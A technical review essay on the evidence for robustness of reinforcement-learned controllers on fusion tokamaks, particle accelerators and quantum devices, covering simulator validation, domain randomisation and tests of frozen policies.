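# Evidence for the robustness of reinforcement-learned controllers on tokamaks, accelerators and quantum devices

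## The machines, the controllers and the kinds of robustness claim

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for research into fusion energy. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that was trained only in a simulator and then used on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne. A conventional controller formed the plasma, then handed all 19 control coils to the network at a preset time during the discharge. The network brought the plasma to the requested shapes and held it there.

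Degrave and colleagues point mainly to how they trained the network as reason to expect it to work on the real machine. Their simulator included the machine's delays, sensor noise and power-supply offsets. Each simulated run used different values for the plasma properties that nobody can know in advance (domain randomisation), and they penalised the network for entering regions where they knew the simulator was poor. These are good reasons to try the experiment, but they don't show how far conditions could change before the network lost control of the plasma, and they list quantifying robustness as possible future work. The same gap between working and being shown to be robust comes up for other controllers that engineers have trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, and then run on fusion plasmas, particle beams and quantum devices.

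### What the controllers control, and what a failure costs

A tokamak's controller uses coils around the vessel to keep the plasma's total current, position and cross-sectional shape on target. Physicists stretch the cross-section vertically because elongated plasmas hold their heat better, but stretching makes the plasma vertically unstable, so without feedback any small displacement up or down grows exponentially. At the high elongation of 1.9 that Degrave and colleagues targeted, the growth rate exceeded 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected displacement would nearly triple in about 0.7 milliseconds. Their network read about 90 magnetic and current measurements and issued new coil voltages every 0.1 milliseconds. Tokamak instabilities normally grow over milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), a study on an American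 tokamak.

Some learned controllers leave the fastest control task to a conventional controller. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that regulates plasma current and position on a machine of the Chinese company ENN. The network runs at 1 kHz, which is too slow to keep the plasma vertically stable on that machine, so a PID controller drives the fast vertical coils. The PID controller computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Good results on EXL-50U therefore reflect the combined performance of the network and the PID controller.

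When control fails badly, the plasma can disrupt, which means it collapses suddenly and can put large thermal and electromagnetic loads on the machine. Those loads rise with the plasma's current and stored energy, so a disruption that only ends the discharge in a small research tokamak could damage a reactor-sized one.

Accelerators are more varied. Magnets steer and focus a beam of charged particles, and radio-frequency cavities speed it up. Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023, *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*) used a network to adjust three focusing magnets and two steering magnets at ARES, an electron accelerator in Hamburg, until the beam spot on a screen had the position and size an operator wanted. Wulff and Lasheen (2026, *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*) worked on the CERN Proton Synchrotron, which supplies the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Their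 controllers adjust two phases and one voltage so that each bunch of particles splits into three equal ones. The controllers act between machine cycles, which come 30 seconds to a minute apart for experimental beams.

At that pace an operator can look at each step and undo it. Other accelerator loops run too fast for that. The LHC's orbit feedback runs at tens of hertz, according to Anzalone's survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), and *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) concerns a loop several orders of magnitude faster.

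Anzalone also lists the effects of excessive beam loss, which can quench superconducting magnets (make them abruptly stop superconducting), damage vacuum components and make surrounding material radioactive. The risk in a trial depends heavily on beam power. Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025), in *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning*, worked on a cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland, part of a complex that delivers a 1.42-megawatt beam. They trained at 20 microamperes, a hundredth of the current at which operators had set the machine up, so that an unstable beam would make less material radioactive. Poor bunch-splitting settings at CERN have a milder effect. They produce uneven bunches, which the LHC tolerates only within a total spread of about ±10%.

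Quantum devices are the fastest of the three kinds of machine and the most forgiving of mistakes. A qubit is a two-level quantum system that stores information, and on superconducting chips the controller acts on it with microwave pulses. *Realizing a deep reinforcement learning agent discovering real-time feedback control strategies* (Reuer, Landgraf and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that reset a qubit to its ground state. After each measurement, the network chose to wait, flip the qubit or stop, and the total delay before a flip was 451 nanoseconds. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses a slower and much larger problem. Its learning algorithm adjusts more than a thousand parameters of the pulses on the Willow processor so that the processor's error checks find fewer errors.

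On a quantum device, a bad action usually produces a wrong state or spoils some data. In the Google experiments, each repetition started from a freshly prepared quantum state, so a poor trial setting did no lasting harm. According to the paper on these experiments, this would change in a long, uninterrupted computation, where every poor setting would degrade the result.

### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

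The trained function, usually a neural network, is called the policy. It turns measurements into actuator commands. During training the policy issues a command, the machine or simulator responds, and a formula called the reward scores the response with a single number. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The training algorithm changes the network's weights so as to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode,

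$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}r_{k}\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In most of the TCV training an episode was up to one second of simulated plasma. The reward measured how close current and shape were to their targets, and breaking an operating limit ended the episode with a large penalty.

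The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the conditions that occur in training, so a policy can have an excellent average and still fail badly in some rare combination of conditions. Designers often penalise failures more heavily or train on harder conditions, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not search for the worst case and gives no bound on it. Any assurance about the worst case has to come from work on the policy beyond training.

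### Three routes to the machine

Degrave and colleagues trained the TCV policy in a physics simulator and then froze its weights. Running a policy on the real machine without further training is called zero-shot transfer. The ARES, Proton Synchrotron and EXL-50U policies were also transferred this way, but their simulators were very different. Degrave and colleagues solved the equations for the plasma's force balance in 5,000 parallel simulations, and training generally took one to three days. Guo and colleagues treated the plasma as a rigid conductor that can move but cannot change shape, which makes the equations linear and reduces the computation needed for training.

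In both cases the policy has adapted to the simulator, and the sim-to-real gap is the difference between its behaviour in simulation and on the machine. Anzalone says the gap can arise because the simulator has the physics wrong, or because the machine drifts with temperature, radiation damage or mechanical settling while the simulator stays the same. Kaiser and colleagues trained many earlier policies that performed excellently in simulation but sometimes did not work at all at ARES. Wulff and Lasheen's two policies each reached their target in all 50 simulated test episodes, but on the synchrotron they could not reliably optimise the splitting unless another network first made a rough correction.

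A model learned from past operating data can replace the physics simulator. The clearest sign of this approach on a tokamak is a study on HL-3, a Chinese machine, cited in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), with "high-fidelity data-driven dynamics model" in its title. Such a model can capture hardware quirks that physics simulators omit, but it has data only on what operators have already done. Degrave and colleagues doubted that TCV's archive was diverse enough to train on, especially for plasma shapes that nobody had yet made. Guo and colleagues object that data-driven simulators need a lot of experimental data and often fail to carry over to other tokamaks. If the archive lacks some condition, a policy trained in the learned model gets no training on it, and a test in the same model will probably not reveal the gap.

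Training on the machine itself avoids the simulator and its errors, which Bukov and Marquardt (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology*, count as a primary advantage of reinforcement learning. However, the early mistakes then happen on real hardware. This matters very little for a qubit, where Reuer and colleagues' network converged in about three minutes, after some 30,000 episodes. Anzalone reports that a policy at AWAKE, a plasma-acceleration experiment at CERN, learned to correct the beam's path with eleven adjustable settings in roughly half an hour of beam time, with the episode restarting whenever an action broke an operating limit. Tokamaks suit this approach much less well, because discharges are scarce and a policy early in training would often lose the plasma before it had gathered much useful data.

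Engineers also combine these training routes. Haj Tahar and colleagues first trained a controller on a model learned from more than 63 days of archived cyclotron data, then continued training it on the cyclotron for a few hours at each operating point.

Test results apply more directly to a frozen policy, because the function in use is the one engineers tested. The Google system keeps exploring and updating to follow the processor's drift, so its current settings may be untested. Evidence about this system's robustness has to concern the learning process, including how badly it can go wrong and how quickly it recovers.

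### Four things that "robust" can mean

A policy that holds the boundary of a tokamak plasma could be said to fail if the boundary strays more than 2 cm from its target. At least four different claims about such a policy could be called claims of robustness.

One kind of robustness claim is that the controller met its targets in the reported runs, for example, "In all 20 discharges the boundary stayed within 2 cm." This is true if the measurements are sound and the paper omits no runs. Using it to predict later runs requires a further argument that they will resemble those 20.

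A claim about a tested range means that the controller met its targets at the tested points within a stated range of conditions. An example is "In simulation the boundary stayed within 2 cm at 500 combinations of plasma pressure and resistance, each between half and double its usual value." The reader has to assume that behaviour changes smoothly between the tested points, which is often reasonable but occasionally wrong.

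A robustness claim can also state, with a given confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than a given value under a specified distribution of conditions. For example, it might state with 95% confidence that the boundary strays in at most 5% of discharges drawn at random from next season's programme. Statistical methods can determine how many runs are needed to support such a claim, but people more easily overlook the distribution.

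A controller's measured success rate can depend heavily on the range of conditions tested, as a simulation study by employees of the company Next Step Fusion shows. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to raise the plasma current in a model of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, and to move the plasma off the inner wall into a "diverted" shape, in which the magnetic field guides escaping particles to a chosen part of the vessel. They tested it on 1,024 scenarios spread evenly over eleven target quantities. The policy formed the diverted shape in 86% of the scenarios, with a success rate of at least 98% for target currents up to 300 kiloamperes but only 59% above that. The rate also depends on the definition of success, since only 58% of the scenarios were still diverted at the end of the episode. Adishchev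 and colleagues believe that many of the failed targets may be out of reach without extra heating, in which case no controller could have met them. The study specifies its tested range unusually well, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the real EAST.

The strongest of the four kinds of claim is a worst-case guarantee, a proof that the controller will not fail under any condition in a stated set, given a model. For example, the proof might show that the boundary of a modelled plasma stays within 2 cm of its target for any pressure and resistance between half and double their usual values. The guarantee includes conditions that were never tested, but it applies to the model, and someone still has to show that the model describes the machine.

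Control engineers routinely calculate worst-case limits for classical controllers. A gain margin of 2 means the loop stays stable if the actuators respond more strongly than expected by any factor below 2. A delay margin of 0.3 milliseconds means it stays stable under any extra delay shorter than that. Engineers calculate both margins from a linear model of the machine and controller, changing one quantity at a time, and the results cover untested values as well as tested ones. A neural network is nonlinear, so the standard calculation does not apply directly. Engineers can approximate the network as linear around one operating point, but the margin then holds only near that point.

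Of the methods in Anzalone's survey, the control barrier function comes closest to a worst-case guarantee. It filters the policy's commands before they reach the machine, changing them where necessary so that a system in a safe state is still in one at the next step. The guarantee depends on how accurately the machine's response is modelled. Anzalone finds that work in high-energy physics has so far relied mainly on penalties in the reward and on clipping the policy's actions, neither of which proves that the machine stays safe.

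Assurance evidence is anything offered to justify one of these four claims. For controllers on tokamaks, accelerators and quantum devices, it includes checks of the simulator against the machine, parameter sweeps (running the finished policy in simulation at many values of uncertain quantities), safeguards and monitoring, the results of live runs, disturbance tests (deliberately changing something on the running machine), and analysis after the run. These kinds of evidence bear on the claims in different ways. For instance, a safeguard that returns command to the old controller may be the best reason to allow a trial, but it is not evidence that the policy works.

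## Checking the simulator against the machine

A simulated test of a policy inherits the simulator's errors. If the simulator leaves out a delay in the power supplies, no number of simulated runs will show how that delay affects the policy. More runs reduce the random error in a success rate, but not an error that all the runs share. How far a simulated result can be trusted therefore depends on how closely someone has compared the simulator with the machine, and in which conditions.

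### Open-loop and closed-loop checks

In an open-loop check, engineers feed the commands recorded during a real run into the simulator and compare its outputs with the recorded measurements. Guo and colleagues checked their rigid-plasma model of EXL-50U this way, starting it from the state of shot 12030 at 500 milliseconds and driving it with the coil voltages measured from then on. The simulated plasma current and radial position followed the real ones closely. The vertical position was less accurate, which they attribute to their simplified treatment of the fast vertical coils. The check did not test their model of the power supplies, which scales and offsets the commanded voltage, because they used measured voltages instead.

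Vertical position is hard to check by replay because the plasma is unstable, so even a nearly perfect simulator would fail. Degrave and colleagues give a growth rate of 150 Hz for a moderately elongated TCV plasma. At that rate, in a linear model, an initial error of one micrometre grows within 100 milliseconds to about three metres, twice the height of the vessel.

A closed-loop check avoids this runaway. Engineers connect the simulator to a controller that has already run on the machine, let it respond to the simulated measurements, and compare the behaviour of the whole loop with the recorded behaviour. The drawback is that feedback corrects some of the simulator's errors along with everything else. Suppose a command $u$ moves the plasma by $Gu$, and the controller sets $u=K(r-y)$, where $r$ is the target position and $y$ the actual one. The plasma then settles at

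$$y=\frac{GK}{1+GK}\,r.$$

With $GK=20$, the plasma settles at 95.2% of the target. If the simulator's value of $G$ is 30% too low, $GK$ falls to 14 and the simulated plasma settles at 93.3%. A 30% error in the model therefore produces only a 2% error in the output, which is easy to miss on a plot.

In *Validation of NSFsim as a Grad-Shafranov Equilibrium Solver at DIII-D*, Clark, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2024) ran GSevolve, an established simulator of the DIII-D tokamak, with the machine's own control software. In one of five simulated shots, the magnetic flux at the plasma boundary was off by 1.1 webers, compared with less than 0.1 in the other four. The error didn't degrade shape control, because the control software works from differences in flux between points, and an offset common to all the points cancels out.

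Timing errors can have the opposite effect. If a simulated loop tolerates 0.3 milliseconds of extra delay, but the real machine has 0.4 milliseconds more delay than the simulator, the simulated plasma stays in place while the real one oscillates out of control. A closed-loop match also depends on the controller. A new policy may issue faster or larger commands than the old controller, and so rely on parts of the simulator that the comparison barely tested.

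### Fitting the EXL-50U simulator to two shots

Guo and colleagues left EXL-50U's fast vertical coils to a PID controller. Xing, Ma and colleagues trained a policy to command those coils (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026), and in August 2026 they published a closed-loop check of their simulator. The simulator uses linear equations but updates their coefficients every 10 milliseconds from the recorded shot's reconstructed equilibrium (the plasma's shape and position, worked out from magnetic measurements). For the check, they simulated 200 milliseconds of two shots, 16911 and 17567, with the machine's operational PID law in the loop and the same gains as in the experiment.

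In the uncorrected simulation of shot 17567, the plasma tended to make large excursions or escape control, although the real controller had kept the real plasma within bounds. Xing and colleagues then multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.6 for shot 16911 and by 2.3 for shot 17567, and added noise at a strength they also chose for each shot. With these changes, the simulation of shot 16911 agreed better with the recorded position and coil current, and the simulation of shot 17567 showed a bounded oscillation comparable to the real one. They show the agreement in plotted traces but do not quantify the error.

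A factor of 2.3 is a large correction. Because the target position was zero, scaling the signal makes the PID controller respond 2.3 times as strongly to any displacement, up to the voltage limit. An unstable plasma needs a minimum response, which probably explains why the unscaled loop lost control. Xing and colleagues introduced the scaling and the noise together, but the noise is unlikely to have steadied the loop. They describe the factor as correcting a mismatch in the diagnostics or the reconstruction, which may be right. But the same factor would also improve the match if the real plasma moved 2.3 times as far for a given coil current as the model predicts. In that case the error would be in the simulator's physics, and the policy would have trained on a plasma that responds too weakly.

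Because the scale and noise level can be adjusted for each shot, the check shows that the model can reproduce the real loop's behaviour at some setting, but not that it can predict a shot it hasn't been fitted to. Xing and colleagues could have tested this by running shot 17567 with the factor fitted to shot 16911. The two factors are within about 13% of each other, so the result might well have been good. The model is also updated every 10 milliseconds from recorded equilibria, which a future shot would not have. These updates make the match easier to achieve because they keep the model's operating point close to what actually happened.

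Xing and colleagues also trained the policy on shot 17567. Their later simulations comparing the policy with PID control used different PID settings and a different measurement model, with a scale of 1.2 and a delay of 1 millisecond. They don't explain how the 1.2 relates to the earlier 2.6 and 2.3, so it is unclear how far the check supports those comparisons. They then tested the frozen policy on simulated versions of four shots, but report no closed-loop comparison with the machine for two of them. In a live discharge, tracking worsened once the plasma current began to ramp down, which they attribute to model mismatch.

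### What the TCV and DIII-D simulators leave out

Physics simulators use general equations and need less fitting to individual shots, but their designers leave out some effects to keep them fast. FGE, the simulator used to train the TCV policies, calculates the currents in the coils and vessel and the plasma's force balance, but not how heat and current spread through the plasma. It assumes pressure and current profiles with a fixed polynomial form and sets them using the total current and two other numbers, one for pressure and one for how sharply the current peaks at the centre. It calculates how the total current evolves using a single resistance and a single inductance. Most of these numbers varied between simulated runs but stayed constant within each run, whereas heating changes a real plasma during the discharge.

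Degrave and colleagues took their figures for sensor delay and noise from a period when the plasma was steady. Their simulator included the power supplies' delays and offsets, but it left out how a real supply can stick at zero current for some time if the requested voltage is too low when a coil's current changes direction. They penalised coil currents near zero in the reward, so the policy learned to raise the voltage when reversing a current.

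"Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning" argues that its live results show FGE to be accurate enough for developing controllers that transfer to the machine. This seems fair for the plasmas tested, but it is a weaker claim than saying that FGE predicts the plasma accurately, because feedback can make up for errors in the model. In one experiment, a policy trained in a simulation with no plasma pressure held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds. So a simulator can be plainly wrong about something and still produce a controller that works. The same simulator might be a poor guide to how often control would fail at high pressure.

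NSFsim, the simulator used to train policies for DIII-D, includes heat and particle transport. Clark and colleagues compared it with five recorded shots, each with a different plasma shape. They fed in the recorded coil currents, so the comparison was mostly open-loop, but they had to add an artificial correction of up to 2.5% of the total magnetic flux to stop the simulated plasma from drifting vertically. They checked the results against a standard reconstruction code, another simulator called GSevolve, and readings from up to 142 magnetic probes and 44 flux loops. NSFsim's typical error in boundary flux was 0.03 to 0.15 webers, lower than GSevolve's in four of the five shots. They don't rank the two simulators on this basis, because GSevolve had to control its plasma while NSFsim received the recorded currents.

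This comparison is good evidence about magnetic shape in quiet plasmas. Clark and colleagues chose shots with low plasma pressure, so that errors in the transport model would matter little, and started each simulation after the plasma current had levelled off. The largest discrepancy came in a shot with high heating power. Because the inputs were coil currents, the comparison didn't test how the power supplies turn commands into currents. Clark and colleagues left validating transport, and NSFsim as a full stand-in for the machine, to later work.

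Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies in NSFsim and ran them on DIII-D, including in strongly heated plasmas. With their first policies, trained with a simplified treatment of heating, the errors in shape and position stayed below 2 cm at low pressure and grew as the pressure rose. For a second set, they took temperature and density profiles from measurements and held them constant during each simulated run, and the errors no longer grew with pressure. The X-point, where the plasma boundary crosses itself, was still typically about 4 cm off vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to the current near the plasma's edge, which they had not controlled in training. They conclude that differences between the model and the experiment were the main limit on precision.

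### A simulator learned from HL-3's archive

In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the physics simulator with a neural network. They trained it on data from 832 successful discharges, keeping some back for testing. The network uses the previous 30 milliseconds of data and the latest coil voltages to predict the plasma current, six shape and position values and 18 coil currents one millisecond ahead. Training a policy against it took 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, compared with days for most of the TCV policies.

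To simulate a longer period, the network takes its own predictions as its next inputs, so errors build up. If each step adds an error of at most $\delta$, and the model multiplies any existing error by at most $L$, the error after $k$ steps is at most

$$\delta\,\frac{L^{k}-1}{L-1}.$$

The policy trained on a 500-millisecond stretch, or 500 steps. Over those steps, the bound is about $100\,\delta$ for $L=0.99$ and about $14{,}000\,\delta$ for $L=1.01$. A small one-step error therefore doesn't show that the simulator stays accurate over the whole stretch unless we also know how errors grow.

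Wu and colleagues used scheduled sampling to reduce the build-up of errors. The network at first received recorded data at every step. Over 300 passes through the data, they gradually replaced these inputs with the network's own predictions, so it learned to continue from slightly wrong values. They also averaged five separately trained networks and made two smaller changes to the design and training. Together, these measures cut the average error by at least 58.8% compared with ordinary training of the same type of network. The paper gives most of the absolute errors only in plots.

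Wu and colleagues tested the network on 70 discharges that it had not trained on, 60 of them more recent than the training data. This is a harder test than a random selection because the machine's condition changes over time. In a separate experiment, they trained the network on plasma currents of 300 to 600 kiloamperes and tested it at 700. Its shape predictions were acceptable, but its predicted current was off by 152.6 kiloamperes and never reached 700. Adding two to four discharges at 700 kiloamperes to the training data removed about 90% of the error. Wu and colleagues interpret this as strong extrapolation, but it also shows that the network can make large errors just outside its training data. Correcting them requires discharges of the new kind, which some other controller has to produce.

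A policy can leave the data in a less obvious way, without any change in plasma current. PID controllers were in command during the archived discharges, including the 70 test discharges. Physicists also tend to repeat similar settings, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the dataset short of diversity. If $f$ is the machine's true response to a command $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat f$ is the network's prediction, the error on past discharges is

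$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\mathrm{PID}}}\big\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\big\|,$$

an average over the states and commands $d_{\mathrm{PID}}$ that arose under PID control. The error that matters for the policy is the same average over $d_{\pi}$, the states and commands that the policy itself brings about. A small value for the first average places no limit on the second.

Training can also widen the difference between the simulator and the machine. The algorithm searches for commands that earn a high reward in the simulator, so if the simulator's network wrongly predicts an excellent shape from some unusual combination of 17 coil voltages, the search is likely to find it and produce a policy that looks good in simulation. Wu and colleagues' policy kept the simulated plasma current within 2.55 kiloamperes of its target, or 0.85%, but this figure measures how well the policy controls the network.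 They reduced the risk by using a recorded discharge as the target, since a policy that tracks it stays near states the machine has already reached, although its voltages can still differ from any in the archive.

### The live discharges on HL-3

Wu and colleagues scheduled the policy for 13 shots in two campaigns, and it controlled the plasma in six. Of the other seven, four failed to form a plasma and three had begun to ramp down before the planned handover at 1.6 seconds, so none of them is evidence against the policy.

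In the first campaign, the policy controlled the plasma for 100 milliseconds in each of three shots. After the PID controller took over again, the plasma frequently disrupted. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the conventional control, which included a fast vertical control system still under development and could not suppress the voltage variations that emerged after the switch. That is plausible, but the PID controller started from the plasma and coil currents that the policy had left, so the policy may have contributed. By the second campaign, the vertical system had matured. The same policy then ran for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds in three shots, and none disrupted.

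In the 400-millisecond shot, the policy brought the plasma's width, elongation and triangularity (how D-shaped the cross-section is) to their targets and kept them there. The plasma's centre stayed off target both radially and vertically, with Wu and colleagues describing the precision as similar to that of PID control. In an earlier shot, they lowered the triangularity targets by 0.2 from their training values. Within 90 milliseconds, upper triangularity reached 0.131 against a target of 0.128, and lower triangularity reached 0.423 against 0.396. In another shot, they froze the coil voltages for 30 milliseconds at the end of the policy's window. The plasma current and shape began to oscillate, which is evidence that the policy's corrections had been keeping the plasma steady.

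Wu and colleagues also used the live runs for a more relevant check of the network, an open-loop check on $d_{\pi}$. They started the network from the measured state at handover, fed in the voltages that the machine had applied under the policy, and compared its predictions with the measurements. The predictions followed the measured trends, including over the 400-millisecond window, though again the only evidence is plotted curves. The measured shapes came from a second neural network, which matches the standard reconstruction code to within 1% and also supplied the policy's inputs, so the comparison would probably not expose an error in that second network. The replays also come only from runs in which the policy kept control of the plasma, which are the runs least likely to have strayed far from the archive.

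## Varying conditions and adding noise in simulation

Even an accurate simulator needs values for quantities that nobody knows exactly before a run, such as the plasma's resistance or the noise on a sensor. Engineers can try many such values during training to design the controller (domain randomisation), or afterwards to test the finished policy (a parameter sweep). Papers often conflate the two.

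Training optimises for a high average reward, which can hide rare failures. For example, a policy that scores 100 in 99% of conditions and zero in the rest averages 99, so training would favour it over a policy that scores 98 everywhere. A reader can't tell these two policies apart from the training ranges, but might be able to from a good sweep of test conditions.

### Training ranges on TCV and DIII-D

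For their single-plasma experiments on TCV, Degrave and colleagues varied the simulated plasma's resistance, its normalised pressure (the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure) and its central safety factor, which describes how tightly the magnetic field lines twist at the centre and so how sharply the current peaks there. They drew each value independently from a log-uniform distribution, so a resistance between half the reference value and the reference value was as likely as one between the reference value and double it. They based the ranges on experimental data and did not give the policy the drawn values. For the experiment with two plasmas in the vessel, they instead varied the two plasmas' conductivities and the starting currents in the ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current.

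The sensor noise and power-supply offsets were also random, with a new offset for each episode, but the power supplies' delay was fixed at a value taken from measurements. The policy therefore learned to handle the expected delay but was not trained on a longer one.

Degrave and colleagues say that the policy has to learn to handle every combination of the drawn values robustly, because it does not receive them as input. Training encourages this, but extreme combinations are rare. With three independent draws, the chance that all three land in the top tenth of their ranges (on the log scale) is one in a thousand, so a policy could do badly there and lose very little average reward. Before each experiment, Degrave and colleagues checked the policy's quality in simulation and ran extensive timing tests on the compiled code. They do not report how the finished policy's performance changed with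 resistance, pressure or safety factor.

In a later TCV study, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) varied the same three properties in training. One policy, trained with a stricter reward for accurate shape, had half the baseline policy's shape error in simulation but a larger error on the machine. They suggest that the real plasma's resistance was near the edge of the training range, and that the stricter policy may have been less robust to it. Running both frozen policies in simulation across the range of resistances would have tested this directly, but they do not report doing so.

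For DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues started each training episode from a plasma state reconstructed from real discharges. One early policy could start from 119 such states, taken from five discharges, and the two later policies from 2,230 states, taken from 14 discharges. They varied the electron and ion temperatures between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts at the plasma's centre (roughly 12 to 58 million degrees) and between 10 and 300 electronvolts at its edge. They also varied the effective charge, which rises with the amount of impurity in the plasma, from 1 to 4, and the starting coil currents by up to ±100 amperes. At every step they added noise to the readings, with a standard deviation of 0.01 millitesla for the magnetic probes, 0.01 milliwebers for the flux loops and 100 amperes for the coil currents.

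The RL24 policies trained on a simulated plasma with no heating beyond that from its own current. Episodes began hot or cold, and the temperature fell as they went on. This saved computing time and exposed the policies to a range of pressures, but most of their training was with weakly heated plasmas. The RL25 policies instead trained on constant, measured profiles scaled by a factor of up to 4, so they could train to hold a high-pressure plasma throughout an episode.

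The new treatment of heating probably helps to explain why only the RL24 policies lost accuracy as the pressure rose on the machine, but the RL25 policies also used a different reference discharge, more starting states and fewer magnetic sensors. Training all the policies on the same data and sensors, then sweeping pressure in simulation, would have isolated the effect of the heating treatment.

Subbotin and colleagues say the range of variation in training defines the region where the controller is robust. For a future power plant, they propose treating everything outside that region as a failure and triggering the machine's protection systems. This would give operators a clear limit in advance. But the training range only shows which conditions the policy was trained on. The policy could still perform badly somewhere inside that range, and it may work well some way outside, as one RL24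 policy did when it kept control of a plasma heated much more strongly than its reference. The published evidence from simulation is a training curve, on which the average reward over 500 episodes reached about 70–80% of the maximum. The results are not broken down by temperature or effective charge, so they don't show where in the training range the policy does worst.

The DIII-D policies also issued commands more often on the machine (every 0.25 milliseconds) than in training (every millisecond). Acting more often usually makes control easier, so the difference may well have been harmless, but a simulated test of the finished policy at the faster rate could have checked this.

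### Randomised training for accelerators

Accelerator controllers have to cope with a beam that changes from day to day. *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (Awal, Hetzel and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy for the line that carries particles from a cyclotron into COSY, a storage ring in Jülich, Germany. The cyclotron's magnetic field drifts, and the beam sometimes arrives as several clusters of particles instead of one. The policy adjusts four focusing magnets and seven steering magnets until the beam has the position and width the operator requested.

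For each training episode, Awal and colleagues drew new values for five groups of quantities:

- the spread of the incoming particles in position and angle
- the beam's overall angle and offset, and its number of clusters
- the strength of the magnets
- the magnets' starting settings
- the offsets in the magnet readings

All of these stayed constant during the episode, but the observation noise changed at every step. The policy also received its last seven observations, so it could infer which version of the beam line it was controlling from how the beam had responded to earlier adjustments. The TCV policies chose each command using only the latest measurements and targets (plus, in some of the 2023 versions, a running average of the current error), so they had much less scope to adapt to a particular plasma during a run.

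Awal and colleagues argue that if the training distribution includes the behaviour of the real beam line, the policy will treat the real line as another sample and should perform well. This is a sensible aim for training, but it has two problems as an argument for robustness. The distribution covers only the quantities that the engineers thought to vary, and the real line may differ in others. Even if the real line does match a possible draw, the policy could do badly on that draw.

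To test whether randomisation helps, the researchers trained separate versions of the policy, each lacking one of randomisation, observation noise, the history of past observations or a special network design, and compared them on five beam-steering tasks. The version without randomisation did worst, and leaving out the noise also made the results noticeably worse. The comparison seems to have run on the real beam line, since the researchers describe it as part of their experimental demonstration and compare the results with a human operator's accuracy.

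This is good evidence for randomisation as a training method, although five tasks is a small sample and the paper does not report how many times each version was trained. Repeated training can give quite different policies. When Tracey and colleagues trained five policies with identical settings to create a plasma with two X-points, the average error in the X-points' location was 0.67 cm, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.49 cm. Even a much larger comparison at COSY would not show how far the incoming beam could drift before the policy failed. Measuring that would require testing one finished policy while varying the beam.

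At the CERN Proton Synchrotron, Wulff and Lasheen mostly randomised the measurements and the starting point. They simulated about 60,000 combinations of the two phases and one voltage in advance, then altered the simulated beam profiles during training to make them more realistic. They normalised the profiles to remove the effect of particle number, added noise at the level measured in empty parts of real profiles, and shifted each profile in time by up to 6 nanoseconds. The policy that sets the phases started each training episode with errors of up to 10 degrees in both phases and 5% in voltage. The policy that sets the voltage trained with phase errors of up to 1 degree, since the phase adjustment could leave small errors.

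They did not vary the beam coming from the upstream accelerators, although they show a real measurement with oscillations that began there. They also left out the forces from the beam's own charge because, they argue, the most relevant of these effects acts on average like a phase error, which the policy can already correct. Even if that is true on average, some beams may behave differently, and the simulated tests can't show whether they do because those tests leave out the effect too.

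### Tests of finished policies

Wulff and Lasheen tested each finished policy on 50 simulated episodes. The phase policy reached its target in 3.6 steps on average and 16 at most, and the voltage policy in 1.64 on average and 4 at most. These figures are useful for judging speed, but the tests used the same simulated environment as the training. On the real machine, the policies struggled when the starting phase errors were large. The simulated data extended to phase errors of 20 degrees, twice the largest starting error in training, so Wulff and Lasheen could have tested larger starting errors without new beam simulations. Such tests might have revealed the problem before the first live run, although differences between the real and simulated beams may also have contributed to it.

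Tracey and colleagues tested a policy outside its training conditions. They trained it to take a TCV plasma through a fixed sequence: raise the current to 150 kiloamperes, stretch the plasma, move it vertically, divert it, and bring it back down. They then froze the policy and gave it different targets in simulation, changing the target current in one set of tests and moving the target shape downwards in another. The highest possible reward was 100.

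| Change to the target | Reward | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 0.5 kA in current, 0.67 cm in shape |
| Current 10 kA higher | 94.7 | 2.8 kA |
| Current 20 kA higher | 89.9 | 5.7 kA |
| Current 50 kA lower | 76.7 | 6.3 kA |
| Shape 2 cm lower | 97.3 | 0.78 cm |
| Shape 10 cm lower | 84.7 | 3.4 cm |
| Shape 20 cm lower | 33.5 | 4.9 cm |

The earlier TCV study suggested 5 kiloamperes as a reasonable limit for the error in current and 2 cm for the error in shape. The policy stayed within these limits when the current was 10 kiloamperes higher or the shape 2 cm lower, but failed to do so with each of the larger changes. With the shape 20 cm lower, it could not divert the plasma. The reward alone would be a poor guide to performance, since a seemingly good score of 89.9 came with a current error above the limit.

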